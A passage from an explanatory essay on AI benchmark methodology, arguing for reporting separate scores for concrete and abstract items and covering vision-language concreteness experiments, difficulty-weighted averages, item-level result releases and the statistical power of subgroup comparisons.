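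The team then sorted the questions into six groups by the average concreteness of their words. The vision models did better in every group, and their lead was largest on the most concrete questions.

However, the team pooled the questions from all seven datasets before sorting them, and the vision models' lead varied enormously between datasets.

| Dataset | Questions | Text model (8B) | Vision model (11B) | Gain | Text model (70B) | Vision model (90B) | Gain |
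|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 86.5% | 89.2% | 2.8 | 93.1% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 65.7% | 78.4% | 12.7 | 89.1% | 91.6% | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 76.2% | 82.0% | 5.8 | 85.0% | 90.3% | 5.3 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 52.4% | 63.3% | 10.9 | 69.9% | 78.9% | 8.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 61.5% | 71.6% | 10.1 | 76.2% | 77.2% | 1.0 |
| PIQA | 1,000 | 35.3% | 71.9% | 36.6 | 54.0% | 74.5% | 20.5 |
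| Social IQA | 1,954 | 64.4% | 71.2% | 6.8 | 65.1% | 78.7% | 13.6 |

PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, makes up only 8% of the questions but accounts for 31% of the smaller vision model's total gain and 25% of the larger one's. The smaller text model's PIQA score of 35.3% is suspicious, because guessing between the two options would give about 50%. With 1,000 questions, a score this low is very unlikely to be bad luck.

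The text model probably had trouble with the answer format. The prompt asked for "just the option letter (A, B, C, D) or number", and an answer in another form may have been marked wrong. In that case, part of the 36.6-point gain doesn't reflect a better understanding of physical objects.

This could easily produce the pattern across the six groups. PIQA's questions are presumably more concrete than average, because they are about handling physical things. On the other six datasets combined, the smaller vision model gained about 7 points. If PIQA made up a fifth of the most concrete group and every other question in it had this average gain, the group's gain would be

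0.2 × 36.6 + 0.8 × 7.1 = 13.0 points.

A group with no PIQA questions would gain about 7. The lead would then nearly double on the most concrete questions even if concreteness had no effect within any dataset. Roy and colleagues don't report how many questions in each group come from PIQA, so the size of this effect is unknown. Comparing concrete and abstract questions within each dataset would be a much better test.

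They do acknowledge another problem, that concrete and abstract words may not be equally common in the training data. They also tested only one family of models.

### Did the vision training change the language model?

An even more basic question is whether Meta changed the language model at all when it added vision. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta inserted extra layers after every fourth of the layers that process text in sequence. The extra layers let the model use the output of an image encoder, and they have no effect when the prompt contains no image.

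If Meta trained only the image encoder and the extra layers, the original layers would keep the same weights, and the vision model would give the same answers to text-only questions as the model it was built on. *Llama Herd Expands*, a news article about the release, says this is the case and that Llama 3.2 can replace Llama 3.1 for text. Vercel, which provides access to the models, also says that Meta kept the language model's weights frozen.

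These accounts are hard to reconcile with a gain of almost 10 points. Roy and colleagues' own measurements also show that the models they compared processed text differently. For each layer, they correlated a word's concreteness with how widely the model spreads its attention when processing that word. In the second layer, the correlation was −0.32 for the smaller text model and −0.28 for its vision counterpart. This layer comes before the extra vision layers, so identical weights and prompts should have given identical values.

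Something besides the extra layers must therefore have differed. The two models may have had different text training, or the software may have prepared their prompts differently. Or the accounts of frozen weights may be wrong, and Meta did update the language model. Images could have improved the model's handling of text only if this last explanation is correct. A simple check would be to compare the weights of the vision model's original language layers with those of the text model. Until someone reports this check for the exact versions used, the study is weak evidence about the effect of images.

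The study's other measurements have the same problem. Roy and colleagues also examined how tightly words of similar concreteness cluster in each model's internal representations, and say the vision models' advantage was largest for the most concrete words. But in their smaller pair of models, the average distance between words fell from 0.76 to 0.66 at the concrete end and from 0.87 to 0.75 at the abstract end. The drop was slightly larger for abstract words, as it was in the larger pair. They also measured the distances in a two-dimensional projection, which can distort them.

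### Rating a word with a picture alongside

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues is the clearest example of an average that hides opposite changes. They had models rate the concreteness of 2,082 words from 1 to 5, sometimes with a picture alongside. The question was always about the word in general, so a good rater should largely ignore the picture.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from 2025. The typical error is the root mean square error, and the average error is positive if the model's ratings are too high on average. The rank correlation is Spearman's, which depends only on how the ratings rank the words.

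| Qwen2.5-VL | All words | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, no picture | 0.984 | 0.765 | 1.136 |
| Typical error, matching picture | 0.943 | 1.069 | 0.821 |
| Average error, no picture | −0.28 | +0.60 | −1.01 |
| Average error, matching picture | +0.10 | +0.95 | −0.61 |
| Rank correlation, no picture | 0.600 | 0.172 | 0.628 |
| Rank correlation, matching picture | 0.629 | 0.154 | 0.520 |

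Pictures that matched the words made the model's ratings of concrete words much more accurate and its ratings of abstract words much less accurate. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so the typical error for all words fell only a little.

The overall figure follows from the two groups. Root mean square errors don't average directly, but their squares do. With 954 abstract and 1,128 concrete words, the overall errors are

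without a picture: √[(954 × 0.765² + 1,128 × 1.136²) / 2,082] = 0.984

with a picture: √[(954 × 1.069² + 1,128 × 0.821²) / 2,082] = 0.943.

Abstract words make up 46% of this list. If they made up more than about 52.5%, and the error in each group stayed the same, the overall result would reverse and pictures would seem to do harm. At 60%, the overall error would rise from 0.93 to 0.98.

The average errors suggest that pictures raised the model's ratings in general, rather than damaging its understanding of abstract words and improving its understanding of concrete ones. Without a picture, the model rated abstract words too high and concrete words too low. With a picture, its ratings rose by about the same amount in both groups, 0.35 for abstract words and 0.40 for concrete ones. This moved the ratings of abstract words further from the human ones and the ratings of concrete words closer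 to them.

By a rough calculation, a general upward shift in the ratings can account for almost the entire pattern. The square of the typical error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. If every rating rose by 0.38, the average increase over all words, and nothing else changed, the typical error would be 1.09 for abstract words and 0.82 for concrete ones. The actual figures were 1.069 and 0.821.

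The rank correlations support this reading, since adding the same amount to every rating leaves the order unchanged. Adding pictures lowered the correlation only slightly among abstract words, but lowered it from 0.628 to 0.520 among concrete words, although their typical error had improved. The overall correlation rose slightly while both group correlations fell, which is possible because a correlation over all words also reflects how well the model separates the two groups.

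The researchers grouped the words by their human concreteness ratings, which were also the correct answers, and this makes opposite changes in the groups' scores more likely. When a model's ratings are too close to the middle of the scale, raising them all makes them more accurate for concrete words and less accurate for abstract ones. This doesn't happen in image retrieval or question answering, where an item's concreteness isn't the answer.

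### Do other models and people react in the same way?

Jiang and colleagues tested five vision-language models. They also tried a plain white picture, to separate the effect of having any picture from the effect of what it shows. The table shows the typical errors.

| Model | Abstract, no picture | Abstract, white picture | Abstract, matching picture | Concrete, no picture | Concrete, white picture | Concrete, matching picture |
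|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.730 | 0.510 | 0.951 | 0.758 | 1.178 | 0.616 |
| InternVL3 | 0.600 | 0.515 | 0.837 | 1.066 | 1.267 | 0.766 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 1.908 | 1.865 | 1.867 | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Pixtral | 1.560 | 0.696 | 1.303 | 0.578 | 1.082 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.765 | 0.803 | 1.069 | 1.136 | 1.277 | 0.821 |

Compared with no picture, matching pictures lowered scores on abstract words and raised them on concrete ones in three of the five models. Pixtral and LLaVA 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Compared with a white picture, Pixtral showed the same pattern as the other three models, and only LLaVA 1.5 was practically unaffected. LLaVA 1.5's ratings had almost no relation to the human ones in any condition, so little can be learned from its results.

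The choice of baseline matters because a white picture isn't neutral. It lowered Gemma 3's average rating by 0.40 points, perhaps because an empty picture makes a word seem harder to see. All five models are also small, with roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the errors may be larger or smaller in current leading models.

To test whether the picture had to match the word, the team shuffled the pictures so that each word got one retrieved for a different word. Qwen2.5-VL became less accurate in both groups, with errors of 0.924 on abstract words and 1.375 on concrete ones, and its overall rank correlation dropped to 0.206. Its ratings rose by 0.12 for abstract words and fell by 0.17 for concrete ones. Unrelated pictures therefore made the ratings less accurate without consistently raising them, whereas matching pictures mostly raised them.

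People show a weaker version of the same effect. In the team's comparison, 50 participants rated 500 words from 1 to 7 on how easily they evoke a mental image. Participants saw the words with either a white picture or a retrieved one. The table shows the typical errors for participants and for Qwen2.5-VL on the same words.

| | Hard-to-imagine words, white picture | Hard-to-imagine words, retrieved picture | Easy-to-imagine words, white picture | Easy-to-imagine words, retrieved picture |
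|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.24 | 1.43 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.62 | 2.32 | 1.19 | 0.97 |

The people's ratings rose by 0.39 on average and the model's by 1.02. For the people, the loss on one group and the gain on the other nearly balanced, so their overall error rose only from 1.15 to 1.20, while the model's rose from 1.42 to 1.76. This comparison covers imagery rather than concreteness, but the two are closely related.

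Three of the researchers judged how well one picture per word fitted its word. By majority vote, the picture clearly matched 72% of the easy-to-imagine words but only 21% of the hard-to-imagine ones, though the judges agreed only moderately. But poor pictures can't fully explain the difference between the model and people. When the picture was unrelated or misleading, people's ratings rose by only 0.05, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose by 0.44.

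The team also tried a simple remedy, telling the model that the picture might be irrelevant and that it should rate only the word. They tested this instruction and four other wordings on Qwen2.5-VL with matching pictures. For the concreteness ratings, the five versions reduced the average size of the error on abstract words by 0.11 but increased it on concrete words by 0.23. Overall, the ratings became slightly worse.

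That is to be expected if the instruction partly reverses the upward shift. The strongest version told the model to prioritize the word if it didn't seem to fit the picture. It reduced the error by 0.35 on abstract words and increased it by 0.38 on concrete ones. This is almost exactly the size of the original shift, but in the opposite direction. Anyone who tested the instruction only on abstract words would have considered it a clear success.

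The remedy worked better for imagery. On average, its five versions reduced the error by 0.11 on hard-to-imagine words and left it unchanged on easy ones. The results still depended on the wording, and one version increased the error on both groups.

### Where the pattern depends on the task

Researchers now also build benchmarks for abstract concepts. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) tests how well image generators visualize them, and it cites *AbsVis*, which compares how people and vision-language models "see" abstract concepts in images. Such benchmarks can track progress on abstract material, but to measure the gap between abstract and concrete items, researchers also need concrete items with the same task and scoring. Otherwise a low score on the abstract items might only mean that the task is hard.

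The evidence that abstract items are harder is strongest for tasks where a system has to connect words with pictures. Hessel and colleagues found that abstract items were harder in all four of their retrieval datasets, and Picturebook's vectors did far worse on abstract words than on concrete ones. But these results come from methods developed in 2018 or earlier, and neither of the main 2026 studies repeats the retrieval test with current models.

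Abstract words aren't harder in every task. GloVe's text-only vectors worked about as well for judging the similarity of abstract words as of concrete ones. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-VL had a smaller typical error on abstract words than on concrete ones without a picture, but the reverse was true with a matching picture. Adding a picture can therefore change which group scores higher, even when the words, the question and the model stay the same.

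Whether images help less with abstract words than with concrete ones depends on how a system uses the images. Adding picture vectors directly helped concrete words and hurt abstract ones, while the adjustment learned from captions helped both. The question is still open for newer vision-language models. Roy and colleagues report larger gains on concrete questions, but differences between the datasets could explain this result.

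## The argument for separate reporting and the objections to it

Hessel and colleagues proposed separate scores for concrete and abstract items without setting out a full argument. Such an argument needs five premises:

1. Evaluators fix the property in advance, so nobody can choose the split to flatter a model.
2. The property predicts performance.
3. An average therefore conceals a weakness, and it also weights the items in a way that nobody chose.
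4. The concealed cases matter.
5. Publishing the separate scores changes what developers work on.

The claim about weighting is mostly arithmetic. The claim about developers is a prediction, and there is hardly any direct evidence for it.

### Who chooses the split

Critics can object that separate reporting invites selective reporting, and fixing the property in advance doesn't fully answer this objection. Suppose a developer splits a captioning benchmark by human concreteness ratings. The developer can choose from two collections of ratings, three rules for scoring a whole caption and three cut-offs, and can keep or drop the captions in the middle of the scale. There are therefore 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible splits. Each is defined without using any model's results, but the developer could still try all 36 and publish the one that makes its model look best.

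Someone, preferably not the developer, therefore has to set the split, including the cut-off. Benchmark makers are well placed to do this. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace-style tasks for AI agents, labels each task with a capability and a difficulty level, so that evaluators can compare groups "without reclassifying tasks after seeing model scores".

Publishing the overall average alongside the separate results limits what a developer can gain by choosing a flattering split. The average is the same however the items are split, so changing the split can only move errors from one group to another.

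Uzunoğlu and colleagues group items by each model's own predictions because fixed groups, in their view, may be incomplete or too coarse to capture how a particular model behaves. They also repeated their analysis with groups that a separate text model had formed once for all the models. The two methods gave similar measures of how evenly a model performs, with a correlation of 0.90. Fixing the groups in advance therefore seems to lose little, at least for measuring evenness.

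A fixed split can still miss the property that matters. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from a task in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, where models have to deduce which animal a character is afraid of. The researchers grouped the puzzles by which models solved them. All the puzzles with the answer "sheep" ended up in one group, nearly all those with "wolf" in another, and most of those with "mouse" or "cat" in a third. The models' success apparently depended partly on which animal they tended to name.

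Probably nobody would have planned a split by animal. Exploratory splits can reveal such problems, but evaluators should confirm the findings on new items before relying on them.

Burnell and colleagues recommend breakdowns by features that researchers have "hypothesized or empirically shown" to affect performance, so the property doesn't have to be a proven predictor. Concreteness qualifies because it predicted success in older retrieval systems, even though the evidence from newer models is mixed. If a model does equally well on concrete and abstract items, readers learn that the average is a fair summary in this respect.

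### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Sun and colleagues give the most precise account of how an average weights its items. They place every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). A benchmark is then a distribution over this scale, and a model's score is its average success rate over that distribution. Readers may care about a different distribution, such as the mix of easy and hard requests their users make.

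Let Δ(z) be the difference between two models' success rates at difficulty z. A leaderboard shows the lead averaged over the benchmark's items, but readers want to know the lead averaged over their own distribution of difficulties.

How far apart the two leads can be depends on the distance between the distributions. Sun and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far items would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's items are at 0.2 and 20% are at 0.8, but readers want equal shares. Then 30% of the items have to move by 0.6, so the distance is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The team proved that

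|lead on the benchmark − lead under the readers' distribution| ≤ L × distance,

where L is the fastest rate at which Δ changes along the scale. If the lead on the benchmark is larger than L × distance, the same model must be ahead under both distributions.

The proof doesn't require the scale to measure difficulty, so the result also holds for abstractness. The bound is exact for Models A and B from the opening section. If their concrete items are at 0.2 and their abstract items at 0.8, A's lead goes from +8 points to −30, a change of 38 points over 0.6 of the scale. If the lead changes at a steady rate, L is 63.3 points, and the bound is 63.3 × 0.18 = 11.4 points. A's lead changes by the same amount, from +0.4 on the benchmark to −11 with equal shares.

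A reader needs to know L to use the bound, and two average scores give no information about it. To find L, an evaluator has to measure how the lead changes along the scale, which means publishing separate scores. The theorem is therefore more a reason for separate reporting than a substitute for it.

For readers with no particular mix in mind, Sun and colleagues recommend a *uniform* distribution, which gives equal weight to every part of the scale. They prove that this is the safest choice if a reader knows how large a model's average lead is across the scale but not where the lead occurs. If a new model is 20 points better on the harder half of the scale and no better on the easier half, its lead is 10 points with uniform weights, but 4 points on a benchmark with 80% of its weight on the easier half.

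Uniform weights depend on the choice of scale, so they are less neutral than they sound. If tasks take a person between 1 and 1,000 minutes and every minute of length gets equal weight, tasks under 10 minutes make up less than 1% of the total. On a logarithmic scale, they make up a third. Equal shares for concrete and abstract items also depend on where the cut-off between the two groups is set. Sun and colleagues call the uniform distribution a default to use when better information is lacking, which seems about right.

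### Lopsided benchmarks and gaps

When Sun and colleagues applied these ideas to 25 benchmarks, 10 were at least 0.10 from the uniform distribution. Eight had a gap of at least 0.10, meaning a stretch of the difficulty scale with no items. The table shows six of the 25. The last column is an added calculation of the average size of the largest gap if the same number of items were placed on the scale at random.

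| Benchmark | Items | Distance from uniform | Largest gap | Largest gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.034 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.105 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.130 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.130 |

The lopsided benchmarks are mostly not the ones with large gaps. Of the 25 benchmarks, only HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has both problems. The gaps in the two AIME mathematics competitions are about the size expected by chance with 30 questions, but HumanEval's largest gap is almost five times the chance level.

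Gaps matter most to developers who use a benchmark to follow a model's training. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark may not detect the improvement, however many times the developers rerun it. Enough runs will reveal an improvement over a wider range.

Neither separate scores nor new weights can fix gaps in a benchmark, because the gaps contain no items. The team therefore had a language model rewrite existing questions to fill them, and human experts checked the results. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, compared with the 35% that perfect placement would have achieved.

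These results depend on the panel of models used to estimate difficulty, and the team chose the 0.10 cut-offs itself. Human concreteness ratings would avoid this dependence. An evaluator could use them to calculate how lopsided a set of captions is, and where its gaps are, before testing any model.

### What else an average can hide

Uzunoğlu and colleagues give an example of uneven performance from the college physics questions in MMLU. Qwen3-14B beat the smaller Qwen3-4B overall, by 69.6% to 58.8%, but the smaller model scored higher on special relativity (71.4% to 57.1%) and electromagnetism (83.3% to 66.7%). These reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because the percentages imply only about 14 questions on relativity and 6 on electromagnetism. The smaller model therefore led by about two questions on relativity and one on electromagnetism.

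The differences within a single model are larger. Qwen3-4B correctly answered all of the roughly 12 questions on solid-state physics but only about 2 of 17 in a group called "physics phenomena". Its overall score of 58.8% is far from both results. But the groups come from models' own predictions, so they may exaggerate such differences.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, looked for changes in success rates on individual questions when OpenAI replaced one model with the next. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a change as reliable if the success rate on a question rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. As a check, they shuffled the models' labels 1,000 times, and the procedure then found almost no reliable changes.

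The three models and three benchmarks allow nine comparisons. The average score rose in six, but in each of those, results got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items. For instance, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, rose by only 1.9 points, while results improved on 11.3% of the items and got worse on 8.3%. The two researchers deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models had mixed success, so these shares would probably be smaller on easier tests.

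Their results also include a split by difficulty on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. The labels came with the benchmark.

| SuperGPQA items | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change, 5.4 to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (156) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% | +8.4 |
| Middle (204) | 69.8% | 70.8% | 72.6% | +2.7 |
| Hard (140) | 53.2% | 54.3% | 53.3% | +0.1 |
| All (500) | 63.4% | 65.7% | 67.1% | +3.8 |

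Easy items make up 31% of the sample but account for about 70% of the total gain. Sol's performance on hard questions was practically unchanged, but a reader who saw only the overall rise of 3.8 points might think it had improved on those too.

The three group scores also hide declines on individual items. No group's score fell from GPT-5.4 to Sol, yet Sol did reliably worse on 24 questions, or 4.8% of the items. Splitting by difficulty therefore shows where the model improved, but only the results for individual items show that some users would find the new model worse.

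### Noise or signal?

Premise 4 fails if abstract items are meaningless. Hessel and colleagues leave open whether abstract concepts are "noise to be discarded" or something harder that models can still learn. As an example of the first view, they cite Kiela and colleagues, whose method ignores pictures for words like "guilt". But Kiela and colleagues still tested the abstract words. A good system should understand "guilt", even though a picture may not help it do so.

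Some items are noise. Hessel and colleagues found 61 captions in COCO that read "There is no image here to provide a caption for". A system could match these captions to their photographs only by luck. They should be left out of a test because they don't describe the photographs, not because their words are abstract.

A simple way to check other items would be to show several people each caption and ask them to pick its photograph from a small set. If most of them succeed, it is reasonable to expect a system to succeed too, however abstract the caption is. If they do no better than chance, the item is noise for this task.

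Even if many abstract items were noise, that would be a poor reason to report only an average. Suppose 100 of the 200 abstract items in a benchmark of 1,000 have no findable answer. Apart from lucky guesses, no model could then score above 90%, and readers of the average wouldn't know why. Separate scores could show models approaching 100% on concrete items but staying near 50% on abstract ones, which would be a good reason to inspect the abstract items.

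### Common words and important words

Kiela and colleagues argue that most of the meaningful words in everyday language are abstract. They report that 72% of the words in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words, are rated more abstract than "war", counting every occurrence of each word.

The figure supports less than it seems to. Very common words dominate a count of tokens, and if the count includes grammatical words such as "of", it partly measures grammar. The team picked "war" because many people would consider it quite abstract, and another word would have given a different percentage. Most importantly, people don't caption photographs or search for images the way they write books and newspapers, so an image benchmark with 72% abstract items would probably be far from what its users need.

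Frequency also isn't the same as importance. A system's expected cost from errors is

sum over all groups of (the group's share of uses) × (the error rate) × (the cost of one error).

Software that describes photographs to blind people might miss 10% of the photographs that show a warning and make mistakes on 2% of the others. If 2% of all photographs show a warning, and each missed warning does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, then warnings contribute 0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.2 to the expected harm. Everything else contributes about 0.02, so the 2% of photographs that show a warning account for 91% of the expected harm.

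The same formula can make abstract items less important. If a search for "beautiful" returns a slightly less beautiful sunset, hardly anyone is worse off, even if such searches are common. Evaluators therefore have to decide for each use whether the hidden cases matter, and word counts are only part of the answer.

Burnell and colleagues describe a medical case where rare errors clearly mattered. An AI system was better overall than six radiologists at detecting breast cancer, but it missed several cancers that all six had found, and the researchers couldn't easily explain these errors. The missed cancers are a good reason for a hospital to keep a radiologist involved, but a hospital that knew only the overall result might let the system work alone.

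Hessel and colleagues also suggest that evaluators should perhaps give more credit for non-concrete concepts. A critic might object that this is a value judgment, but so is giving every item equal credit. On the invented benchmark, Model B gets 64 fewer concrete items right than Model A and 60 more abstract ones. B therefore scores higher overall once an abstract item is worth about 7% more than a concrete one. Separate reporting lets readers apply their own weights, so no one has to settle on a single weighting.

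### One number, or something between one and many

Buyers who have to choose one model may prefer a single score, and 30 group scores would be little help to them. But different buyers need different scores. Abstract captions might make up 2% of a furniture shop's captions and 40% of those at a photo agency whose customers search for "trust" and "loneliness". The table applies several summaries to the two invented models.

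| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average (20% abstract) | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| Weighted for the furniture shop (2% abstract) | 89.0% | 81.8% |
| Weighted for the photo agency (40% abstract) | 70.0% | 77.2% |
| Worst group | 40% | 70% |

An average weighted by expected use is enough for a single buyer if the buyer knows the mix, the mix stays roughly the same, and errors in both groups are about equally harmful. But the publisher of a benchmark result doesn't know every buyer's mix. The shop and the agency can each calculate the number they need from the two group scores, but not from the 80.0% alone.

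Buyers can also differ in what they accept as a correct answer. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring tolerated small deviations in format. A company whose software reads the answers would notice the decline, while a person reading them might not.

The *worst-group score* is the model's score on whichever group it handles worst. No mix of the groups could produce a lower average, so the score works as a kind of guarantee. However, it does not reflect performance on the other groups. A model with 41% on both concrete and abstract items would rank above Model A, which has 90% and 40%. If the worst group contains many faulty items, they also limit how high the score can go.

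A full curve of success against concreteness needs no cut-off, and it can show both the gradual rise Hessel and colleagues found in COCO and the threshold they found in Wikipedia. Its main drawback is that it requires many items along the whole scale. Evaluators with fewer items often fit a simple curve that can only rise or only fall, which can hide real patterns. For example, such a curve would not show that GPT-5.4 did better on SuperGPQA's middle items than on its easy or hard ones.

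Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest adding a single number that indicates whether the average is representative. They call it *Harmony* and compute it as follows:

1. For each group, calculate K = exp(−((accuracy − average) / b)²), which is close to 1 if the group's accuracy is near the average. The value of b depends on how widely the groups' accuracies typically vary, and is at least 0.02.
2. Multiply each K by the group's share of the items, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Call them p.
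3. Calculate −Σ p log p / log k, where k is the number of groups.

The result is 1 if all the values of p are equal and approaches 0 if one group dominates.

Harmony can be useful for comparing benchmarks with many groups, but it works badly with two. With only two groups, b grows in proportion to the gap between them, so the size of the gap cancels out. Models A and B both have a Harmony of 0.39, although A's gap is 50 points and B's is 12. A model with the same accuracy on both groups would get only 0.72, because the groups differ in size. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present Harmony as a complement to group scores. For concrete and abstract items, reporting the two scores takes almost as little space and is much clearer.

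For most purposes, the best compromise is probably to publish the average with two or three group scores beside it, and to put a curve in an appendix if there are enough items.

### Would developers respond?

Burnell and colleagues expect detailed results to help developers find and fix weaknesses. They also describe pressures against reporting such results. AI research rewards the best overall score, conferences limit the length of papers and leave little time to write them, and some researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to compare progress on a group of items on which systems do poorly before and after a benchmark began to report that group separately.

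Xu and Wu mention a July 2026 statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI that gives some indirect support for separate reporting. Sottiaux said that before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had concentrated on average and median usage and missed cases where usage was much higher. The statement concerned usage, not accuracy, but it is an example of developers overlooking something their summary figures left out.

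Even developers who want to act on separate scores may not know how. Hessel and colleagues point out that training could give abstract examples more weight, or give up on them and concentrate on concrete ones, and that it isn't clear which would work better. Developers could also raise the abstract score by training on material that closely resembles the test, without making their systems any better at abstract language in general.

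### Four guidelines, and what has happened since

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues put their recommendations into four guidelines, which in shortened form are:

1. Break results down by features that are likely to affect performance, and explain any decision to combine scores.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically and annotate the items.
3. Publish every recorded result for each system on each item.
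4. Publish the information about each item, including its labels and annotations.

Publishing the results for each item may matter most for comparing concrete and abstract items. Burnell and colleagues note that such results are useful even without annotations, because other researchers can add features later. Anyone with the captions, the results and a list of words rated for concreteness can make this comparison, even if the original evaluators never thought of it.

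Developers already follow the first guideline in part. About 80% of the language-model benchmarks in the review cited in the opening section gave scores for some subset of the task. OpenAI reported its results for FrontierMath's hardest tier separately, which suggests that developers will publish a split if the benchmark comes with one.

More detailed breakdowns are rarer. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gives full marks to AgentBench, which counts several types of failure, such as invalid actions and wrongly formatted answers, for each of its environments. Most of the other papers fell far short of this. The audit covered types of failure and not properties of items, but a paper that doesn't break down its results by failure type may well not break them down by item property either.

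Progress on releasing item results has been slower. Burnell and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that claimed a compressed model, a smaller version that costs less to run, performs as well as the original. None had released the item results an outsider would need to check the claim. Three had released item results for other tasks, and 13 had released nothing suitable. Item results for a benchmark with a few thousand items would take up only a few megabytes.

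Both audits are small and cover special kinds of work, so they don't give a rate for the whole field. But *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also reports that evaluators routinely discard item results after computing the average.

Some researchers are now building the infrastructure to change this. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a common format that records who ran a test, the settings they used, and the output for each item where available. Xu and Wu released all 135,000 of their responses. The largest of these efforts is OpenEval, the archive that accompanies the call for standardized releases, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. A researcher could rate the words in those items for concreteness and calculate separate scores for many of the models without running any new tests.

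## Small groups, many comparisons and confounded properties

Splitting existing results costs little, but each group score rests on fewer items than the average does, so it is less precise. The *standard error* measures this. It is roughly how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar items. If every answer is either right or wrong,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n),

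where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. At 50% accuracy, where it is largest, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 items, 3.5 with 200 and 7.1 with 50. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 50% on 50 items is compatible with anything from about 36% to 64%.

NIST points out that this formula makes the intervals too wide for readers who care only about the benchmark's fixed list of questions. So two models can differ significantly on the list but not on the wider population of questions.

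### How many items a comparison needs

To compare two separate groups of items, an evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / gap²

items in each. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting a real gap of the stated size. For a 5-point gap near 50% accuracy, n is about 1,570. A 10-point gap requires about 390 items per group, and a 20-point gap about 100.

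The smaller group limits how precisely the gap between groups can be measured. With 800 concrete and 200 abstract items, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is about 11 points. Adding unlimited concrete items would only lower this to about 10, but using 500 items of each kind would lower it to 9.

Comparing two models takes fewer items if both answer the same ones. Some items are hard for both models, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of two models with accuracies of 65% and 60%. Each needs 1,471 questions if they answer different ones, but 1,028 are enough if they answer the same ones and their results have a correlation of 0.3. Kotawala also contrasts this method with an unpaired formula that he attributes to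 Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes shared questions.

What matters in a paired comparison is how often the two models disagree, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that is detectable with 80% power:

smallest difference ≈ 2.80 × √(share of items on which they disagree / n).

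With 200 abstract items, the smallest difference between two models that a study can reliably detect is 6.3 points if the models disagree on 10% of the items and 12.5 points if they disagree on 40%. The study will miss smaller differences more often. "No significant difference" on a small group is therefore weak evidence that the models are equal.

Even large benchmarks often can't separate models with similar scores. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, Kotawala looked at the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models among the top ten. In four pairs, the gap was too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power. A group of a few hundred items could reliably detect only much larger gaps.

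If an evaluator can't add more abstract items, they can run each existing item several times. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further runs help less and less, because they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

### Items that share a source

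All these formulas assume that the items are independent. COCO has five captions per photograph, so 200 abstract captions might come from only 40 photographs. If a system can't make sense of a photograph, it will probably fail on several of its captions. The variance then grows by a factor known as the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. With five captions per photograph and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 200 captions are worth only about 67 independent ones.

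Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems each came from a different template, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points. When ten problems came from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, and in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

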